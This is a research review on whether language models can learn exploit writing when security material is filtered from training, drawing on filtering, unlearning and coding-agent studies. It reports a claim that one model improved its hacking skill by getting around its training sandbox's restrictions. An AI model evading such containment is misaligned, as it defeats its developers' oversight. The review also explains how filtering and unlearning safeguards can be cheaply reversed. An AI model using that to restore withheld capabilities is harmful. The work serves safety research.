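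Filtering text can't remove hands-on physical skill from a model, because the text never contained it. Lacking that skill would still hold back the person doing the work, even if the model supplied every relevant fact. Withholding material is most effective for facts and for procedures that are hard to test.

This is a good reason to take examples from biology. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, living material behaves unpredictably, and a language model can't carry out laboratory work by itself. The relevant documents are also scarce. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 papers, part of a set of datasets and tests that they say cost more than $200,000 to create. They suspect that somebody trying to restore the missing knowledge would struggle to get good data. Biology was also a practical choice because several leading developers had warned in 2025 that their models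 might soon help people without expertise to produce biological weapons, and a standard test of related knowledge already existed.

However, that test is multiple-choice, and even its questions on tacit knowledge can cover only know-how that somebody has written down. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model lacking a fact can still use it if it is in the prompt.

### How much of this applies to software

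The argument is weaker for software than for biology, because many of the facts an attacker needs are in the target itself. A model with a program's source code can look up how large a table is or what happens to a long message, but it can't learn how a virus behaves from the virus's name. The unintended instructions in Dullien's theory of exploits are also in the target.

Experiments are also quick and cheap. Xiaomi gives its model a running copy of the program, so the model can try an input, look at the program's memory and revise the input within moments. Anthropic put the cost of trying one CyberGym task 30 times at about $45. With a limit of $2 per vulnerability, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 percent of the vulnerabilities. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced vulnerabilities in 66.7 percent of programs.

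If every attempt at every task had an independent 28.9 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be more than 99.99 percent, by the formula in the previous section on practice. But a third of the programs withstood all 30 attempts, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Some of those failures may be due to missing knowledge that repetition doesn't provide, and others to a lack of skill.

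A group of failures teaches a model nothing through the advantage formula, but the model can learn from each failure while it is still working if it reads the error messages. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let a model work repeatedly on 749 software repair tasks while keeping a record of its attempts and the feedback. The model solved 5.3 percent of the tasks on average without the record and 76.4 percent with the record in the prompt. The retained records included successful attempts and the tasks were specially selected, so the gain on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. Still, the model produced the useful information itself, by running code.

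Tacit skill is also less of an obstacle than it is in lab work. An agent attacks software by typing, so it doesn't need manual skills like pipetting. Some of what exploit writers know has never been written down, so it is missing from the training data. But if a model can learn it through practice, as Millidge's argument implies, withholding texts about exploit writing won't be enough to keep the model from learning it.

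The argument that a model would lack the knowledge it needs is stronger for software it can neither read nor run. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* predicts that models will do worst on systems unlike their training data, such as industrial controls, medical devices and the custom software of regional banks. An attacker might not have a copy to experiment on, and a failed attempt on the real system could alert its owner. The essay adds that an expert in such a field could supply what the model lacks. Withholding that knowledge from the model would therefore hinder novices more than specialists.

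Security also involves arbitrary facts, such as strong passwords, that a model can't work out. Many tasks in *Minerva* require the exact label for a threat from a long official list, in which most labels are rare. A model that hasn't memorized the label can only guess, and a wrong guess often provides no clue to the right one. But labels matter more to analysts than to attackers, who can exploit a vulnerability without knowing its label.

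### Where the views disagree

The three positions lead to different predictions about what researchers should find. Each prediction is stated here in its purest form, though many people would accept some mixture of them.

| Question | General skill is enough | Practice is decisive | Scarce knowledge is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model infer knowledge missing from its training data? | Mostly, from ordinary code and documentation | Partly, with practice filling the gaps | Not if it consists of arbitrary facts or tacit skill |
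| What happens if developers remove texts about attacks? | Little changes | Little changes, if the model still succeeds often enough to start learning | The model loses the ability and can't easily regain it |
| How does a model do on flaws nobody has recorded? | Well, in line with its programming skill | Well on the kinds of task it has practiced | Poorly when the target is unfamiliar or hard to test |
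| What happens if developers leave out targeted training? | Little changes | Ability falls sharply, especially at writing exploits | Little changes, as long as the texts remain |

The last question is hard to test because a model can practice skills that nobody meant to teach it. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* states about 70 percent confidence that Mythos Preview improved its security skills by being rewarded for getting around restrictions in its training environment. If that is right, a developer who leaves every security task out of training can still train a model's security skills by accident.

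## Can a model work out what its training data left out?

If a developer removed all malicious code from the training data, the model could still learn to write it in two ways. It could infer a missing fact from other facts, as someone might work out a colleague's age from the year they finished school. Or it could combine skills it learned separately to do a task that wasn't in its training data. Researchers have tested both, mostly on harmless material.

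### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered through its training data, none of which appear in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Owain Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer without writing out any steps, the model has to recall that she was born in 1989 and then that Camilo José Cela won that year.

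Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could reconstruct a dangerous fact that a developer had censored, since hints of it might survive in, say, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They used harmless facts as stand-ins. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of short examples that each revealed a little about a hidden fact, and then asked about the fact itself. The five tasks were:

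- Locations: the examples give distances and compass directions between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model has to identify the city.
- Coins: each example gives the result of one flip, and the model has to say how biased the coin is.
- Functions: the examples give inputs and outputs of an arithmetic rule, and the model has to state the rule.
- Mixture of functions: the outputs come from two rules, neither of which has a name, and the model has to identify both.
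- Parity learning: the examples say whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even, and the model has to give the value of each hidden number.

In the first task, one of the hidden cities was Paris, labeled "City 50337." One training example put it 16,900 km from Sydney and another 11,800 km from Santiago. The Sydney distance alone places the city on a circle with a radius of about 3,100 km, centered on the point opposite Sydney on the globe, in the Atlantic near the Azores. The researchers had added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded the result, so the Santiago distance only narrows the circle to an arc running roughly from southern France across Britain to the sea south of Iceland. Further distances shorten the arc. The researchers compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away, so no single example was enough to identify it.

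GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. To check whether it was naming famous cities at random, the researchers also measured how often it gave each name regardless of which label they asked about. A model that knew the five names but not which label went with which would score at most 20 percent by this measure. GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred. When given a dish that people eat in the hidden city and four dishes from nearby countries, it put a probability of 57 percent on the correct one.

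The training seems to have stored the answer in the model. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline. But they didn't let it reason step by step, as current models usually do, so the result doesn't show that training is a better way to give a model clues.

The failures matter more for censorship. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The main experiment therefore used only famous cities. A censored fact about a hazardous subject is more likely to resemble Ankara than Paris, because it is obscure and the model could mistake it for a similar, better-known fact.

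Performance on the other tasks was uneven:

- GPT-3.5 gave the hidden 0s and 1s their correct values with 80 percent probability, where guessing would give 50.
- It stated simple rules such as *x* + 14, and even *x* + 883, but struggled with rules that both multiply and add.
- On the mixture of two rules it did poorly, though better than the baseline.
- It couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-4 could.

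GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. In a test relevant to long procedures, GPT-3.5 had to apply one inferred rule to the output of another. It beat the baseline by only 6 percent, even though it had practiced such combinations on other rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to do this kind of reasoning where it would matter for safety.

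### What later models do

Later experiments suggest that the ability depends heavily on the model. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could use facts from its training to pick the best explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The fine-tuning data contained no sample conversations.

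The researchers then filled the prompt with replies in one chatbot's style and asked the model for its name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It used that name 49 percent of the time with no replies in the prompt, so the German replies clearly raised the rate. GPT-4o didn't identify the other two chatbots by name, and GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of the ability.

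In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The GPT-4o trained on the descriptions needed four rounds to reach the level that an ordinary GPT-4o reached in seven, so training on descriptions of a behavior made it easier to learn by practice. If this holds for security skills, texts about attacks could speed up targeted training even when they aren't enough by themselves. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one odd behavior, and GPT-4o mini learned no faster after the same training on descriptions.

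A model's inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models draw both correct and invented conclusions from new facts through the same mechanism, deducing implications by associating concepts. A model that fills a gap in its knowledge this way may be unable to detect whether the result is correct.

None of these experiments tested current models on hazardous information censored from their training data. For questions that need several silent reasoning steps, like the one about Taylor Swift, Owain Evans recommends starting with recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls "a notable update on past work." So the older results on such questions are probably a poor guide to what models can do now.

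### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023) make the best-known argument that models must combine skills in new ways, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills, and that a model needs all of them to predict the text well. A larger model that makes fewer prediction errors must therefore have improved at combinations of skills as well as single skills. Under their assumptions, this improvement extends to combinations that never occurred in the training data, and a model ten times larger can handle combinations of roughly twice as many skills.

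The number of possible combinations makes the claim plausible. With 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of four is

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 = 41,417,124,750,

or about 41 billion. If every set needed its own example of 100 tokens, the examples would fill 4.1 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the whole prepared portion of The Stack v3. Sets of five would need about 825 trillion. This overstates the problem somewhat because one text can illustrate many sets at once. For example, a text that uses ten skills contains 210 sets of four. But the count grows so fast with the size of the set that no collection can keep up for long.

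A model that succeeds on sets of skills drawn at random from the whole range must therefore be combining skills in ways it never saw. The count doesn't show that any model succeeds this broadly, or that such a model would succeed on a particular set. A model could manage 95 percent of all combinations and still fail at the few needed for an exploit, because those aren't chosen at random.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument by asking models to write a few sentences on a random topic using a random set of skills, drawn from lists of 100 fairly rare topics and 101 language skills. One request was for three sentences about dueling that combined metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and reasoning from what is usually true. Most models did poorly with three skills, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that at least a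 third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, combined skills and topics in ways that never appeared in its training text.

A later paper, *Skill Neologisms* (2026), controlled the training more directly. It took a small Llama model that was bad at two kinds of logical argument and taught it each kind separately, with 300 examples of each. None of the examples contained both kinds. The model could then write short texts that used both, with high accuracy.

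Neither test requires the model to work out which skills it needs, which is a hard part of writing an exploit for a particular target. The Skill-Mix prompt names the skills, defines them and gives an example of each, so the model only has to combine them.

### Learning from documents that show a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the training data models get the skills they might combine. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (internal weights), and searched a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining data for those that had most influenced particular answers.

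The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. The researchers estimated the effect instead:

influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

*θ* is the model's weights, *L* is its prediction error on document *x*, and *f* is the log-probability of the answer. The symbol ∇ denotes how fast a quantity changes as the weights change, and *H* describes the curvature of the total error. Read from right to left, the formula converts the document's push on the weights into an estimated shift in the trained model, and then into a change in the answer's log-probability.

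For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger one's. For simple mathematics problems, the researchers found the answer among the top documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although the sample contained answers to some of the problems. The influential documents showed the method instead. For all 20 questions in which the larger model calculated the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included one that explained the calculation or implemented it in code. Code and the question-and-answer site StackExchange made up a far larger share of the top documents than of the data as a whole.

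This supports the idea that a model can solve a problem it never saw if it has read how to solve similar ones. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the procedures don't even need to be about a real subject. In that paper, models trained first on structured data with no everyday meaning later learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

But the findings of Ruis and colleagues support only a modest version of the general-skill view. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems, but mostly not with a different kind of mathematics. A model would have to generalize further to write exploits after reading about debugging. The researchers also examined only a small part of the training data. They concede that rare documents outside the sample might have mattered more, though they think this unlikely.

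### Where combination fails

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reached a much more skeptical conclusion. The researchers studied multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, which all require many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones. Showing it the intermediate steps didn't fix this.

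The researchers suspected that the models were matching pieces of each problem to pieces they had seen before. Consistent with this, the partial calculations behind correct answers tended to be more common in the training data. Some models also reached the right answer through wrong steps. On one kind of multiplication problem, 82.3 percent of the correct answers had at least one error in the working.

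These results don't flatly contradict those of Ruis and colleagues, who chose problems that their models solved at least 80 percent of the time. A model may apply a procedure well to short problems but fail to carry it through on long ones. Newer models still have this problem to some extent. Sharma and Chopra, whose programming test is described below, cite a 2026 study of whether models can recognize a certain class of mathematical functions. Scores were near-perfect for functions built from two layers but fell to about 0.2 out of 1 for functions built from 100.

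Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Suppose a model goes wrong at each step with probability *ε*, and a model that has gone wrong returns to the right path with probability *c*. If its chance of being right after one step is *s*, its chance after the next is at most

(1 − *ε*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*).

Over many steps, this limit approaches *c* / (*c* + *ε*), where *c* is the recovery rate and *ε* is the error rate. The researchers assume that *c* is very small, because a model that has made a mistake can recover only by luck. With an error rate of 5 percent and a recovery rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of being right falls toward 2 percent.

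The same formula gives a very different result if the model can check its work. With the same 5 percent error rate, its chance of being right approaches 91 percent if it finds and repairs half of its mistakes at each step. The models of 2023 wrote their answers from beginning to end without testing anything. Tests on unfamiliar programming languages show that a model can do much better when it runs its code.

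### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems to solve in esoteric languages, which people design to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their values. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. These languages do appear in public code, but rarely.

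The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but even with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the esoteric languages. Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Running the program and revising it up to five times helped a little more.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the same problems to coding agents. An agent could run its programs any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three solutions per problem. Two models appear in both studies, and the table shows the percentage of problems each solved. The prompted scores are the best from the five ways of prompting.

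| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

For comparison, Python has 684,596 projects by the same count.

Although nobody had suggested it, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck by hand. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working parts, so the model no longer had to track every detail itself.

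When the researchers banned it, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Even 29 is far more than the five GPT-5.4 had solved with limited feedback, so unlimited testing probably helped a lot too.

Weaker agents gained almost nothing from a written description of the method. Given the description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when it also got a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. The still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Understanding a strategy and implementing it are apparently different skills, and some models lack both.

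Ordinary coding tests did not reveal these differences. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real repair tasks from Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2. Their averages over the four esoteric languages were 11.3 and 99.7 percent. Skill at familiar programming work is therefore not enough to predict how well a model will program an unfamiliar machine.

Other studies have also found that exploration and testing matter. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent explored the documentation of Cangjie, a newer programming language, and checked its own code. It did significantly better than models that had extra training on the language or automatically received relevant passages. This method depends on good documentation and informative error messages.

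A model can't deduce which words a programming language's designer chose for its commands. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks that depended on FORM's own idioms. The best model completed 46.9 percent of 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to general symbolic programming, so it must have picked up some FORM in training.

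### From unfamiliar languages to exploits

Brainfuck is a fairly good stand-in for the "weird machine" that Dullien describes, the accidental computer inside a flawed program. Both have awkward, low-level instructions and require long programs that a small mistake will break. A model that builds its own tools for programming in Brainfuck could plausibly do the same for a weird machine.

Writing an exploit differs from writing Brainfuck mainly in that the programmer has to infer the instructions rather than read them in a manual. GPT-3.5 could barely combine two rules it had inferred, but it had to do this without writing out its reasoning, using rules it had absorbed in training. An agent that can run the target software can test each guess before building on it, and the tested rule is then in its context. The weak results on out-of-context reasoning are therefore a poor reason to expect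 weak exploits, at least against software the agent can run.

Those results are more relevant when the model can't run experiments, as in much of biology, because it then has no quick way to find out that it has inferred the wrong answer.

The tests on esoteric languages also came with a clear goal and a program that reported whether each solution worked. A crash is an equally clear signal, but an agent may see little sign of progress between causing a crash and controlling the machine. If it can't tell a promising failure from a dead end, its recovery rate in the formula falls toward chance. Sonnet 4.6's improvement with the helper library suggests that published exploit tools could partly compensate for this in a middling model by supplying working parts it couldn't build itself. GPT-5.4 built such parts without help in Brainfuck, where it could test each one.

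## What happens when hazardous material is removed from training

The experiments with hidden cities and Brainfuck show what a model can work out from harmless material. A more direct test of what a model needs is to delete a subject from the training data, train a model from scratch and see what it can't do. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly by deleting biology or medicine.

### How filtering differs from unlearning

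In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model ignorant of a fairly harmless body of biology that stands in for knowledge of biological threats. The full version of their filter has four steps:

1. A language model goes through a collection of papers on the unwanted subject and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the collection without further checks.
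3. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents, reads the remaining ones and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The program deletes every document above a chosen threshold, and the developer trains a new model on the rest.

The word search takes little computing and cleared more than 91 percent of the main collection, so the classifier needed less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. But a word list is crude, and in the data for the last stage of training, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents the list had flagged.

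Unlearning starts from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model a little more so that hazardous text produces random internal activity while other text produces the same activity as before. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such methods and found none that produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the hazardous data. Many methods only keep the hazardous knowledge out of the model's output and leave it in the model.

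Filtering hazardous material out of the training data shows what a model learns without it. Unlearning can't show this, because the model was first trained on the material, which may have improved its other skills.

### A model that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one model on unfiltered data. The strictest filter deleted every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in the last stage. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage and deleted 4.96 percent there. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to keep the number of tokens the same for all models.

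The test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25 percent, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

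The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of papers they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than the unlearned ones in nearly every test. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge from them.

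The filtered models could still use a fact that was in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it, so a filtered model with a search tool may add little to what that person could already do. This is less reassuring for software, because an agent that reads a manual on exploitation can also carry out what the manual describes.

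### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

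Their classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers tried two ways of using these labels. In one, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never receives them.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford compared the filtered models' prediction error on medical papers with that of models trained on everything:

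slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error.

For the largest models, removing documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and replacing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold one. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects in larger models.

A 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a much smaller increase in prediction error in medicine. If, say, error fell by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in computing, 7,000 times as much computing would lower it by only about a third. Filtering still had a large practical effect. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria." Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology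 but not in subjects less related to medicine.

The trend with size is encouraging for developers who want to filter, but the largest model in these language experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a few in the prompt. They also note that their classifier finds text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the skill. For exploits, a page on how a program manages its memory may teach more of the skill than a news story about a hack, even though only the news story looks like security material.

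### Putting the knowledge back

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered models harder to retrain. They removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20 percent of all tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them.

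To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its prediction error on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model did than the unfiltered one on medical and biology questions before fine-tuning, measured by the probability it assigned to the correct answers.

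| Method | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Recovery after DETER took 20.36 times as many tokens as recovery after document filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, the ratio was only about 3. The model treated with RMU scored lowest on medicine at first but recovered after very little fine-tuning, so a low test score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

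Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even 2.09 million tokens is small in absolute terms. It is about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. Undoing document filtering alone took only 0.10 million tokens, which seems inconsistent with the resistance to 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The different measures probably explain part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but answering questions about them requires the facts. The hazardous biology was also a much narrower subject than medicine.

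*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that read protein sequences instead of text. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8 percent of the entries. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the larger ones were also worse at ranking the effects of mutations in them. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

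As in the language experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With a filter that removed only viral proteins, increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters produced 36 percent of the improvement on viral mutations that it produced without filtering, and 99 percent of the improvement on other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored average performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had a suitable dataset. If they are right, the main obstacle to undoing a filter is getting the data. Such data is easier to get in security than in hazardous biology, because so many exploits and explanations of them are public.

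The protein study also gives mixed evidence on whether related material can make up for what was removed. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models must have learned each family largely from its own sequences. But when they fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it also got better at ranking viral mutations. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Practice on ordinary coding tasks might similarly restore some of what a security filter removes, though proteins and programs are very different.

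### Unlearning the answers to security questions

For software, most of the evidence comes from unlearning. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, tested the model Zephyr-7B on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Their method lowered its accuracy from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, its accuracy fell only from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. RMU, another unlearning method, did slightly worse on both tests, leaving accuracy at 28.20 percent on the security questions and 57.50 percent on MMLU.

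The method groups the unwanted texts by topic and records the model's typical internal activity on each. When a question resembles one of the topics, the method steers the model's activity away from that pattern. It removes nothing from the weights, so anyone who can switch off the steering gets the original model back. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can block access to security facts with little loss of general knowledge, but not how a model would program if it had never learned those facts.

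A low score on these multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that a model can't write exploits, because they test whether it recognizes facts. *ExploitGym* (2026) counts a success only if the agent uses the vulnerability named in the task to run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a hidden string. An agent that doesn't know some fact about the target can read the code or run an experiment. Another agent can know every fact in the quiz and still fail to combine them. Even a practical test can miss this difference if it only requires a crash, as the scores of Xiaomi's two models showed.

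Multiple-choice scores can also fall while dangerous knowledge remains. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) gave biology questions without answer choices to a 14-billion-parameter model treated with RMU. The model answered 8.4 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, down from 42.7 percent before treatment. But at least one of three language models acting as judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 percent of its responses. The figure was 38.7 percent for questions whose correct answer was itself usable hazardous detail. The judges did not check whether the detail was correct, so some of it may have been wrong.

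A model's test scores can also rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology to confuse them further, but the models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false texts taught the models enough biological language to exploit quirks in the test.

### What a security filter would take with it

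Can a developer remove security knowledge without making the model worse at debugging and writing secure code? The answer probably depends on which of three kinds of material the developer removes:

- exploits, malware and instructions for writing them;
- reports of vulnerabilities and the patches that fix them;
- ordinary bug reports, fixes and tests.

Removing exploits and malware from the training data would probably make a model only slightly less useful to ordinary programmers. Losing the vulnerability reports would do more damage, because a model learns from them why, for instance, a program should check the length of a message before storing it. Without them, a model might write code with more vulnerabilities. Ordinary bug reports and fixes may be enough for a model to learn to find flaws like the one in FFmpeg, but no developer could remove them and still expect a good programming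 model.

Some unlearning results suggest that hazardous knowledge can be removed without damaging other abilities. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports greatly lowering a model's score on offensive security questions with minimal effect on its answers to general computing questions. But answering computing questions is a different skill from debugging a program, and debugging is closer to writing exploits than most computing knowledge is.

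The biological experiments suggest that removal damages knowledge of neighboring subjects. Every method in the table above raised the error on biology questions, even though the target was medicine. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained simply to refuse hazardous biology questions also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. They propose leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model, marking it with a special token during training and teaching the model to refuse when the token is absent. That model refused 33 of the 166. In another experiment, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions.

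Rathi and Radford found less conflict between a model's ignorance of a subject and its ability to refuse the right questions. After the same refusal training, models whose medical training tokens had been replaced refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, and they refused few other questions. These models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing two branches of medicine. A coding model with a similar weakness might recognize that a request is about security but be unable to tell an attacker from someone fixing their own server.

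Finding the material is also a practical problem. *RedSage* (2026) shows that a classifier can pick out security articles from ordinary web text, in this case to give a model more security knowledge. The final selection, from about 15 trillion tokens, had about 13 million documents and 11.7 billion tokens. Malicious code is probably harder to find than articles, because it resembles ordinary code and may have few telltale words. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that developers can't easily be sure they have removed every harmful example from collections as large as those used to train leading models. In Rathi and Radford's tests, even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective, though stricter thresholds helped to compensate.

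Deleting the material also takes it away from defenders. Anthropic has experimented with filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls the method "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted one version for vetted security researchers and another for the public would have to train two models.

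### The missing experiment

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closest to removing security knowledge from a model that still learns to program. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four specialized subjects, including cybersecurity papers. For comparison, they trained filtered models on data that left out some of these subjects.

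Their own method keeps all the material in training but stores each subject mostly in its own small module. When the model trains on a cybersecurity paper, the security module always learns from it, and the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Switching off the module afterward removes most of what the model learned about cybersecurity. In a second set of experiments, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering the material out before training, and both methods removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models.

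But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could write exploits, and their filter covered papers rather than malicious code or bug reports. No published study appears to have removed security material from a code model's training data and then tested whether the model could write exploits. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes roughly the reverse, fine-tuning an existing Qwen model on examples of exploit writing. That can show what extra examples add, but not what the model could have done without ever seeing any.

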